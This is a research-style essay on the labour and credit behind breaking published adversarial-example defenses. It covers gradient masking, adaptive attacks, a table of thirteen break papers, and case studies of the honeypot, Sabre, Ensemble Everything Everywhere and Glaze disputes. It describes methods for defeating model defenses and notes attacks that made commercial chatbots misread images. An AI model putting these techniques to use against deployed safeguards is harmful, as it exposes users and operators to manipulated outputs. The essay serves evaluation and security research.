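# Who breaks published adversarial defenses: labor, credit and citation

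## What it means to publish a defense and to break it

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too faint for a person to see make an image classifier put the picture in the wrong category. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks. The idea has since spread to speech recognition, malware detection and chatbots, where the wrong output may be a harmful answer that the model normally withholds.

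Researchers responded by publishing defenses, methods that their authors claim will keep a model correct, or safe, on adversarial inputs. By 2018, Carlini had counted more than 200 papers proposing one (*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*). Many of these defenses failed. NIST describes a history of authors testing defenses against fairly weak adversaries and other people then breaking them with stronger attacks. These attackers are also researchers, and they do most of their work after a defense is published.

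### What the authors of a defense claim

A claim of robustness means little without a description of the adversary, which security researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The adversary's goal may be to cause any mistake or one particular mistake. The makers of a malware detector, for example, worry much more about a malicious program passing as harmless than about the reverse. In most of this literature, capability means the size of the allowed change. Authors pick a measure of distance D and a budget ε, and the adversary may replace an input x with any x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε. One common measure for images caps the change to each pixel separately. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs,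 authors often set the cap at 8/255, or eight steps on the brightness scale of each color. The guide's rule about knowledge is to assume that the adversary knows exactly how the defense works. Cryptographers have had the same rule since the nineteenth century, and it suits published defenses because anyone can read the paper. When the adversary also has the model itself, researchers call the setting white-box.

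Within a threat model, the main figure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an input should count only if the model correctly labels every x′ within the budget. Nobody can check this directly, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may move up to eight steps in either direction, the number of permitted pictures has nearly 3,800 digits.

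Evaluators instead search for a misclassified picture, usually by using the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attack nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, trims the result to stay within the budget, and repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times. Finding a misclassified picture proves that the model is not robust on that input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have been poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measurement.

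A smaller group of defenses comes with mathematical proofs, which instead give a lower bound on robustness. Carlini and colleagues prefer a proof where one is available. But in 2019, proofs covered only specific test inputs, and the best unproven defenses often appeared to withstand far larger changes to the input. Most published claims of robustness have been based on tests with attacks.

### An example with invented numbers

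Suppose a team publishes a defense for a classifier that correctly labels 930 of 1,000 clean test pictures (every number here is invented). The defense rounds each pixel to the nearest of sixteen brightness levels before classification, to remove small malicious changes. The team runs a well-known gradient attack, unmodified, with a budget of 8/255. The classifier still labels 900 pictures correctly, and the team reports a robust accuracy of 90%.

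An outsider reads the paper and notices the rounding. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded output, so the computed gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The team's attack began at a random point inside the budget, computed a gradient of zero and never moved. The 30 extra mistakes came from the random starting noise. The outsider changes only the gradient computation, treating the rounding step as if it left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true. The classifier still rounds the picture when it produces its label. With the same model, budget and pictures, the classifier now labels 4 out of 1,000 correctly under attack, a robust accuracy of 0.4%.

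The outsider used an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defense with knowledge of how it works. The team used a fixed attack, so its 90% measured how poorly that one attack coped with rounding. Carlini compares the mistake to that of a cipher designer who shifts every letter by 13 places, learns that people decode the messages by shifting back 13, and moves to 14, which stops the old attack but makes the cipher no safer.

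Scores against fixed attacks are also not comparable to scores against adaptive attacks. A new defense that scores 90% against fixed attacks has not beaten an older one that scores 10% against adaptive attacks, yet Carlini called this the most common comparison in the 2018 literature.

### Gradient masking

The invented defense fails because of gradient masking, the usual reason. It hides the signal that standard attacks follow, so it looks robust but isn't. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found gradient masking in seven of the nine defenses they examined from one conference. They also introduced the trick of ignoring a step when computing the gradient, which works on defenses with a component, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Some other defenses randomize the input or the network, which makes a single computed gradient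 unreliable, so the attacker averages over many random draws. A few pass the input through a long loop of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker then restates the problem in different variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

Authors often mask gradients unintentionally, but masking leaves symptoms. An attack that doesn't use gradients should do worse than one that does, and if it does better, something is probably blocking the gradient. The attack's success rate should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, since the adversary can then substitute a different picture.

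Knowing the symptoms of masking has not been enough to prevent bad tests. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), a blog post about thirteen newer defenses, complains that authors now argue at length, and wrongly in every case, that their results do not come from masking. The technical paper behind the post, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), gives a more mixed diagnosis. For several of the thirteen, the authors' own attack maximized a quantity that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have found nothing. Masking is only the most familiar way for a test to fail, and a defense that passes every check for it may still have been badly tested.

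### What counts as a break

A break is a demonstration that a defense gives much less protection than its authors claimed, under the conditions they set. Suppose they claim robustness to changes of size 1.5 or less by one measure of distance. Carlini and colleagues write that an attacker who fools the model with changes that are small by some other measure has found something useful but has not broken the defense, because its authors never claimed to stop such changes.

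An attack breaks a defense when it refutes the reported accuracy and the test that produced it, so not every successful attack is a break. One of the nine defenses in the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues was a form of adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples until it learns to classify them. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, but they did not count this as a break because the result did not contradict the published claim. A break also need not reduce accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues set out to show that each original evaluation had overstated how robust the defense was, and they left open whether some of the underlying ideas could improve robustness.

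### Why outsiders do the checking

The authors could in principle find these failures first, but they have little reason to. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has, as Carlini puts it, a negative result that nobody will publish. Carlini does not suspect bad faith, because strong attacks take time to develop, authors have little time, and no one demands such attacks.

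Authors have become more conscientious about testing their defenses. By Tramèr and colleagues' account, the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen of the defenses they chose. A common shortcut was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. This seems to me the more telling half of the evidence on motive, because these authors did the required testing, which is hard to do well when you hope the attack will fail.

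Reviewers check the work next. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, most prominently NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which review papers on a fixed schedule. The NeurIPS (2026) timetable gave reviewers four weeks, from May 29 to June 25. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook encourages but does not require authors to submit code. Code goes into the supplementary material, which reviewers do not have to read or run. In *Position*, which argues for reforming the conferences, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) say that in their experience, finding a deep flaw and demonstrating it conclusively takes much longer than several weeks.

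Expertise is also scarce. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each of the three conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers. With so many, a few will go to reviewers who have never tested a defense, and some of those papers are accepted by luck.

A paper usually stays unchanged once it is published. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the large conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach an erratum, and that nothing requires authors to withdraw. The NeurIPS handbook allows minor changes for a short time after the conference, and the organizers can revoke a publication for ethics violations or if nobody presents it. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) covers falsification, collusion and similar misconduct, and its sanctions apply to people rather than papers. None of these provisions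 addresses a defense published in good faith with a weak evaluation.

Critics have more places to publish than they did when Carlini complained about negative results. In 2026 NeurIPS let authors label a submission "Negative Results", but the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines require such a finding to contradict a popularly held understanding. Another broken defense might have trouble qualifying because so many have been broken before. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running program for re-testing published results, had become an official track that year. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes the arrangement as an experiment.

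Breaks fit a little awkwardly under reproducibility, since anyone who reran the team's attack in the invented example would get 90% again. Schaeffer and colleagues had such cases in mind when they proposed a track for "refutations and critiques", and their examples of results that may reproduce and still mislead include work on machine-learning security. All of these routes lead to a new paper and leave the old one in the proceedings without a notice.

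Checking a published defense is therefore left to whoever chooses to do it. Publication records help show who does this work, and case reports, workload estimates and tests of automated attackers help show how much time and effort it takes. Peer reviews and awards help show what formal credit people earn for it. Citation counts and readings of later papers help show whether a break changes how later researchers cite and use the broken defense.

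## The publication record: who broke which defenses

A small number of people have done most of the published checking. Thirteen papers and posts from 2016 to 2024 broke 57 defenses. Nicholas Carlini, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and then at Google, wrote or co-wrote the ones that broke 39 of them. The work was much more concentrated up to 2020 than afterwards, when teams in Tübingen, London and Munich broke sixteen defenses without any of the main earlier attackers.

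### Berkeley, MIT and Tübingen, 2016 to 2018

Carlini and David Wagner, also at Berkeley, attacked defensive distillation in 2016. This defense trains one network on the outputs of another. By 2017 several teams were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Even when allowed to wrongly reject up to half of all ordinary pictures, the detectors caught only half of the adversarial ones, which is no better than chance. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had expected even against an attack that ignored the detector.

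The next month, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defenses makes a strong one. All five authors, including Carlini, were at Berkeley. They broke two published defenses that combine weaker parts, then combined three existing detectors and broke that combination too. Adversarial examples needed barely more distortion to get past all three detectors than to get past the strongest one alone.

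In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke three more defenses in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. MagNet, one of the three, had claimed protection only against an adversary who knows the classifier but not the defense's own parameters. Carlini and Wagner kept to that condition by training their own copies of the defense and attacking those, and at least 99% of the resulting images also fooled the original. An existing attack defeated the other two defenses every time. Carlini and Wagner had added one of those two, APE-GAN, to their original list because it worked so much like MagNet.

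Anish Athalye of MIT joined Carlini and Wagner for the 2018 study of gradient masking. They tested all nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and broke six completely and one partly. The partly broken defense, by Samangouei and colleagues, first replaces each picture with a similar one from an image generator. An ideal attack would have reduced its accuracy to zero, but because of flaws in the generator, accuracy stayed at 55%. The two defenses that held were both forms of adversarial training.

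In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, released that April, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced both white-box defenses at that year's CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, to 0% accuracy. They used only existing techniques and made smaller changes to the inputs than the original authors had considered.

In July, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), all at MIT, tested adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its adversarial version. Its authors had claimed 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The MIT researchers measured 0.6%, as they reported in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Running the defense authors' own attack for 100 steps instead of 20 was enough to lower the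 accuracy significantly. The defense's authors accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released, so the break strictly applies only to the released models.

Independently of this work, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge at the University of Tübingen examined a defense in April 2017 that pushes a network's internal signals to their extremes. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017), they trained such a network, and it still classified 96.6% of pictures correctly under a simple gradient attack. But the computed gradient was exactly zero for nearly all of the pictures, so the attack had not changed them. Once they stabilized the gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 1.7%. They had no access to the original code and said they could not be certain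 the same attack would work on the original networks.

### The 2020 study and its authors

By 2019 these groups were writing together. Their guide to testing defenses had nine authors, four from Google Brain, three from MIT and two from Tübingen. Several of them had built defenses that were later attacked. Nicolas Papernot had proposed defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2016. Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin had co-written the paper that proposed logit pairing. Aleksander Mądry's version of adversarial training was one of the two ICLR defenses that had withstood attack.

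Florian Tramèr at Stanford, Carlini at Google, Brendel at Tübingen and Mądry at MIT published the thirteen-defense study in February 2020. They considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, and picked one when two used the same idea. They reported on every defense they picked, so they did not reach thirteen out of thirteen by leaving out failed attacks. They also contacted all thirteen teams before submitting. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

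### Attackers outside this group

Four researchers at DeepMind were finishing a similar study when Athalye and colleagues published theirs. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced the accuracy of four defenses to 10% or less. Their main tool estimates which direction to change a picture by comparing the model's outputs on slightly different random versions of it, without using the true gradient. Three of the four defenses were also in the ICLR study, and Athalye and Carlini attacked the fourth two months later. The DeepMind study therefore adds no defenses to the list of broken ones, but it is valuable evidence because a separate team using a different method got nearly the same results, including that adversarial training held up.

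In 2022 Croce, Gowal and colleagues at Tübingen, DeepMind and Everyday Robots, a robotics company in Munich, published *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They examined nine defenses that adjust the picture or the model during classification. All nine original papers had overstated the defenses' robustness, but by very different amounts. Four defenses collapsed, including one that fell from a reported robustness of 51% to 3.7% and another that fell from 65% to 12.6%.

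The other five lost only about 5 to 13 percentage points. But each was built around a model that was already robust, and none did better than that model alone; four did slightly worse. A test-time defense is meant to improve on the underlying model, so it is reasonable to say that all nine failed, although a stricter standard for failure would count only the four with larger losses.

Kang and colleagues made one of the smaller errors in a test that looked careful. They used AutoAttack, a standard attack suite, to make adversarial images on the underlying model, then tested the defended model on them. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when its attack fails. Because the underlying model was robust, the attack failed on most images, so most of the test images were not adversarial.

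Attackers turned to graph neural networks late. These models classify items in a network, such as papers that cite one another, and an adversary attacks them by adding or removing links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) found 49 published defenses, almost none of which had faced an adaptive attack. The four authors, from the Technical University of Munich and the CISPA security research center, sorted the 49 by approach. Before running any experiments, they chose seven, usually the most cited of each kind, including one of Geisler's own. All seven lost a large part of their reported gains, and many did worse than a network with no defense.

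Carlini's most recent entry is a May 2024 post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, about a defense accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line of the authors' test code reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

The table lists these thirteen works. "The six" are Athalye, Carlini, Wagner, Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry, who between them wrote the 2018 ICLR study and the 2020 study.

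| Date | Authors | Where they worked | Tested | Broken | Any of the six? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Carlini and Wagner (distillation) | Berkeley | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Apr 2017 | Brendel and Bethge | Tübingen | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| May 2017 | Carlini and Wagner (detectors) | Berkeley | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Jun 2017 | He and colleagues | Berkeley | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Nov 2017 | Carlini and Wagner (MagNet and others) | Berkeley | 3 | 3 | Yes |
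| Feb 2018 | Athalye and colleagues | MIT, Berkeley | 9 | 7 (one partly) | Yes |
| Feb 2018 | Uesato and colleagues | DeepMind | 5 | 4 (all in other rows too) | No |
| Apr 2018 | Athalye and Carlini | MIT, Berkeley | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Jul 2018 | Engstrom and colleagues | MIT | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Feb 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | Stanford, Google, Tübingen, MIT | 13 | 13 | Yes |
| Feb 2022 | Croce and colleagues | Tübingen, DeepMind, Everyday Robots | 9 | 9 (4 on a strict count) | No |
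| 2022 | Mujkanovic and colleagues | TU Munich, CISPA | 7 | 7 | No |
| May 2024 | Carlini | Personal website | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Some large studies are missing because they measured something other than a break. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, with Phuong Ha Nguyen of eBay, tested nine defenses against adversaries who cannot see inside the model. Seven gave only marginal gains over an undefended network, but the study did not compare these results with what each defense's authors had claimed. Four of the nine were already in the other 2020 study and one was the team's own, so including them would add at most four defenses.

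Yao, Bielik and colleagues at ETH Zürich and the company LatticeFlow ran an automatic search for attacks on 24 defenses and, for ten of them, found attacks clearly stronger than AutoAttack (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, 2021). Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The table also leaves out the 2025 study of language-model defenses, which used human attackers alongside automated ones.

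### How concentrated the work is

The thirteen works report 61 breaks. Four are duplicates, which leaves 57 different defenses. Papers with at least one of the six as an author broke 41 of them, or 72%, and only other people broke the remaining 16. If the test-time study counts for four breaks instead of nine, the share is 41 of 52, or 79%. Papers with Carlini as an author broke 39 defenses.

This agrees with the 2024 post, in which Carlini claims to have broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. The table's count drops from 39 to 36 if the ten detectors are counted as the seven papers they came from.

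The share is high partly by construction, since the six are the people who wrote two of the biggest studies. But another list is similarly concentrated. Engstrom and colleagues cited seven earlier papers that had invalidated the claims of defenses, and Carlini is an author of six of them. That list isn't neutral either, because Athalye helped write it and it omits Brendel and Bethge.

Many researchers have broken a defense, but very few have done so repeatedly. Twenty-seven people wrote the thirteen works, and 23 of them appear on only one. Carlini appears on eight, Wagner on four, Athalye on three and Brendel on two.

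It is harder to say how much the field needed those few. Of the 39 defenses Carlini broke, other people in the table independently broke four. But a researcher has little reason to repeat a successful attack, so someone else would probably have broken some of the other 35 eventually. A few people do go back to broken defenses, which confirms earlier results but doesn't increase the number of defenses checked. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* appeared six months after Carlini and Wagner had broken MagNet, and *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) came out three months after the MIT paper on the same kind of defense.

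For each of the 40 defenses broken by February 2020, at least one of the six was an author of a paper that broke it. Other people broke 16 of the 17 defenses in the later rows. The table is less complete for the later years, though, so this may not be a handover. The 2024 post links to eleven of Carlini's papers on breaking defenses, and only seven from before 2024 are in the table. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), another attack on several detectors, is also missing. It is safer to conclude only that by 2022 at least two teams could break defenses at scale without the six.

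They drew on the six's methods, which more researchers knew than regularly used. Six of the nine attacks in the test-time study used gradient tricks from the 2018 ICLR study. Mujkanovic and colleagues based their choice of defenses partly on the 2020 study and took one of their measures of attack success from Carlini and Wagner.

University researchers did most of the work. Eleven of the thirteen works have at least one university author, and at least three have a company author. All the institutions in the table are in the United States, Britain or Germany. The papers list affiliations but not career stages, so they don't show how much of the work students did.

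Carlini expected more people to be breaking defenses by now. Adversarial machine learning was once so small a field that few people could break a defense and fewer wanted to, but in the 2024 post Carlini estimates that hundreds or even thousands now could. Carlini also offers dinner to anyone who breaks a new defense from one of the four main security conferences before Carlini publishes an attack on it.

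Some researchers with the skill to break defenses have attacked commercial products instead. Tramèr, now at ETH Zürich, co-wrote *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). The team used techniques about a decade old to make GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models misread pictures, with success rates between 22% and 100% in hundreds of attacks. They describe robustness to adversarial pictures as still largely unsolved. They did not target a published defense, so this work does not add to the count of breaks.

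### Failed attacks and untested defenses

In the table, attackers broke 57 of the 59 different defenses they tested, or 97%. This is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail, because an attacker who fails to break a defense has little to publish. Attackers usually write a note about a single defense only when the attack worked.

Studies that fixed their list of defenses before testing are better evidence. The 2018 ICLR study, the 2020 study and the graph study together tested 29 defenses and broke 27, so selective publication cannot explain most of the failures. Two of the three still chose their targets for variety or for citations. The ICLR study is the closest to a census because it covered every accepted defense of one type at one conference. It broke seven of nine, a lower rate than in the other two, but that is a small sample from a single year, and researchers who proposed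 later defenses tested them more carefully.

Unpublished breaks are missing too. Carlini's dozen are known only because Carlini mentioned them, and other researchers may have broken defenses without publishing the results. A reader who finds no attack on a given defense cannot tell whether it withstood several attempts, was broken privately or never interested anyone.

Most defenses probably have no published break because few researchers were interested in attacking them. The table's works from 2016 to 2018 tested defenses from 26 papers, roughly one in eight of the 200 or more that Carlini had counted. The graph study tested seven of 49, and its authors deliberately favored well-known defenses with public code. An obscure defense without public code is harder to attack and less rewarding to break, so the record contains the least evidence about the defenses that had already received the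 least scrutiny.

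## Case reports: how much work a break takes

Attackers rarely record how long a break takes. The most exact figure comes from 2020, when Carlini recorded an entire successful attack on a defense that CCS, a leading security conference, had just accepted. The attack took about two and a half hours. The dispute over Sabre, a defense from 2024, lasted months, although each attack on it needed only a trivial edit to the code.

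### The honeypot defense

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed a detector that sets traps for attacks. The defender trains the network to misclassify any picture that carries a secret pattern. This creates an easy route to a wrong answer, which ordinary attacks tend to find. The resulting adversarial pictures produce internal signals much like those of the secret pattern, so the defender rejects any input whose signals are too close to the pattern's. With a trap for every category, the detector caught about 94% or more of the pictures from each of six standard attacks, while wrongly rejecting 5% of ordinary pictures.

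After CCS had accepted the team's paper, Carlini offered to test the defense, and the team shared its code early. Carlini started recording before opening the code, and published the session with a commentary as *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020). The measure of success was the detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

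Carlini spent the first 59 minutes setting up, writing an ordinary gradient attack and confirming that it reproduced the results in the defense's paper. The stronger attack then took 13 minutes to bring the AUC down to 0.40, worse than guessing. Another 70 minutes of improvements brought it to 0.017.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, explains the improvements. The first attack worked on fooling the classifier and evading the detector at the same time, with a fixed weight on each. This wastes part of the permitted change, because the attack may keep working on the classifier after fooling it. The improved attack works on one aim at a time. While the picture is misclassified, each step only makes it harder to detect. When the picture is classified correctly, Carlini's program removes the part of each step that would make detection easier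 and uses the rest to push the picture toward a wrong label.

The defense's authors had tried the first formula themselves, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them. Tuning may be part of the reason. Carlini found by trial that a weight of 5 on evading the detector was too small and 10 was too large, and settled on 8.

Carlini concludes that people vastly overestimate how hard it is to break defenses, and that the work is often mechanical. But he was already experienced, having broken ten detectors with the same kind of formula three years earlier. The two and a half hours also exclude everything before he opened the code and all the writing afterwards.

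In their published paper, Shan and colleagues described Carlini's attacks and agreed that they break the basic version of the defense. They then proposed using several traps per category and checking a random selection of the network's signals, and gave preliminary results suggesting that both help. Carlini did not test this final version, which is why the title of his paper calls the break partial.

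### Thirteen defenses in two months

Carlini calls the honeypot time typical and says the attacks in the 2020 study of thirteen defenses took about as long. At two and a half hours each, thirteen attacks would take about 33 hours. Yet Carlini also says the four authors had spent two months on the study. Nobody has said how much of their working time it took, but even one day a week each would add up to about 280 hours.

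Much of the difference probably came from work that the attack alone does not require. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper for possible weaknesses, studied the source code, wrote down their hypotheses and revised their attacks as they learned more. They documented this whole process for each defense because earlier break papers had usually shown only the attack that finally worked. They also offered the team behind each defense the attack code or the adversarial images so it could check the result.

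This part seems to have gone smoothly, because all thirteen teams had published their code or supplied it on request, and none of the twelve that replied disputed the result.

### Sabre

Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, filters malicious noise out of a picture before it reaches a classifier. IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, accepted the paper for its May 2024 meeting. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre and 29% of the time against the strongest earlier defense.

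The first sign of trouble was in the paper itself. Carlini pointed out that the authors reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against an adversary who may change every pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so this adversary can change any pixel to middle gray and turn every picture into the same gray square. A classifier that always receives the same square can only guess, and with ten equally common digits it will be right 10% of the time, so no defense can have a robust accuracy above 10%.

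Diallo and Patras accepted the theory but replied that it does not guarantee that any particular attack will find such pictures. They were right, but this also means their figure was not evidence of robustness, because an attack that leaves accuracy above 10% under these conditions has missed a solution that anyone can write down.

They had also reported that a speech classifier protected by Sabre was right 84% of the time on unaltered recordings and up to 96% under attack. They said this was because Sabre filters noisy inputs more heavily and removes natural noise along with the malicious kind. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the recordings alone would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

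The cause was in the test code. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the code ignored Sabre's filter when computing the gradient, a trick from the 2018 ICLR study. But the filter had a usable gradient, which the trick discarded. Carlini removed the trick by editing one line. On MNIST, with the usual budget of 0.3, accuracy then fell below 5%, and it reached 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of seven. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%. Sabre's authors acknowledged the result.

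They then said their first code release had been incomplete and published a second version, which rounds pixel values before filtering. Their paper did not mention rounding. They told Carlini they had always intended to round and had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. Carlini objected that rounding could not be unimportant if the defense failed completely without it.

The rounding code had a bug too. The authors had written it to have a gradient, but the gradient led attacks away from the adversarial examples. This time Carlini added the trick by editing one line.

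The second break was less clear-cut than the first. On MNIST, the revised Sabre rounded every pixel to black or white, and the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Carlini still counted this as a break because, in a 2017 paper, attacks on the same rounding without Sabre had succeeded just 13% of the time. The attack succeeded every time with finer rounding and on CIFAR-10, though Carlini had trained the CIFAR-10 model with the authors' code. The authors replied that CIFAR-10 needed a different adjustment.

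They did not say what the adjustment was. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask for the code, a description or the place in the paper that explained it. Carlini then appealed to the conference's program chairs, but several exchanges with them produced nothing new. On May 6, two weeks before the conference, Carlini published an account of the affair. Several people Carlini respected had argued against publishing it.

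In late May the authors released a third version with about 300 lines of changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line. The attack paper ended up covering four breaks across three revisions of the code. For the last one, Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, sent the resulting images to the authors and asked them to confirm that the attack worked. Carlini says they were unwilling to check, so this break lacks the confirmation that the first one had.

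Carlini printed Diallo and Patras's written reply in full. They had understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing whichever of several standard attacks works best on each input, and had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work. They considered attacks that do not use gradients to be outside their threat model, but an adversary who can compute gradients is free not to use them. They also objected that Carlini had used GPT-4 to point out flaws in their paper, but he had checked its answers and the flaws were real. The reply addresses criticisms of the evaluation but not the six weeks of emails, for which there is only Carlini's account.

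Nobody logged the hours spent on Sabre. About nine weeks passed between the second attack and the third version of the code, but much of that must have been waiting, since six emails do not take long to write. Finding which line to change was a small part of the work. Carlini also had to study each new release, train a model, write a paper and a post, and keep both up to date. In the post, Carlini complains of spending "an inordinate amount of time" correcting such mistakes.

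Sabre took more work to break than the honeypot defense mostly because of what happened after the first break. Both teams amended their defenses. Carlini didn't test the amended honeypots, and the job took an evening's work plus a short paper. He did test every revision of Sabre, and had to start again with each new release. A team can prolong this work, intentionally or not, for as long as it keeps releasing changes.

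### An attack with a bug

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that copies a picture at several resolutions, adds noise to the copies, and combines predictions from many layers of a single network. That November, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

Fort tried to reproduce the attack with a program that tracked the size of the changes, and got inconsistent results. He found the cause in the attackers' code and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its changes within the limit of 8/255 but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change was about 16/255 after two rounds and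 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after twenty, which is more than half of the brightness range. Anyone can see a change of that size, and the defense's authors had never claimed to resist it.

Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. When Fort ran an attack that stayed within the limit, the defense kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. Fort called this figure preliminary and had used a stronger model than the attackers had.

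The attackers then redid the work with three researchers who had been testing the same defense separately. In the corrected paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), they used a simple average in place of the complicated rule that combines the layers' predictions. They attacked this simplified model and used the resulting pictures against the real defense. That change and some more standard techniques, such as averaging the gradient over many random draws, reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. A second attack with a different search procedure gave similar results, 14% and 16%. They used only 100 pictures from each dataset, but the drops are far too large to be sampling error.

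Both sides now agree that the near-zero result was wrong and that the defense offers some robustness. Fort's 20% does not contradict the attackers' 14%, because the attackers worked with the released code and Fort used a larger model. The corrected attack still breaks the released version. The larger models were not public, so the attackers could not test them.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack on this defense should count, because some of the altered pictures mislead people too. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two such pictures with a short list of categories to choose from, and most people labeled an altered house a road, as the model had. Two pictures are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own altered pictures resembled the new category while others did not.

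The first version of the attack had four authors, including two of the field's most experienced attackers, and they missed the bug. Fort, who had the strongest motive to doubt the result, found it within weeks. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial pictures and measuring them with a separate program that does nothing else. In the honeypot recording, Carlini had similarly tested the pictures on a clean copy of the defense before declaring it broken. Such checks add a little work to an attack, but a wrong attack paper makes work for the defense's authors too.

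### Glaze

The dispute over Glaze concerned a tool that artists use to add faint changes to their pictures, so that an image generator trained on them fails to learn the artist's style. The attacker is a forger who wants to train on the pictures anyway. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Their best method, which requires no special skill, adds random noise to the protected picture and then runs it through an existing program for enlarging images.

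Proving that it worked took much more effort. No formula measures whether a picture captures an artist's style, so Hönig and colleagues needed people to judge. They trained generators on 18 pictures by each of ten artists and produced pictures from ten prompts. Five people judged each comparison for quality and five for style. Across three tools and five copying methods, this came to 15,000 judgments. Most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in protective tools, so the researchers hired online workers. The Glaze team was unable to share its code, so the researchers had to use the released Windows program.

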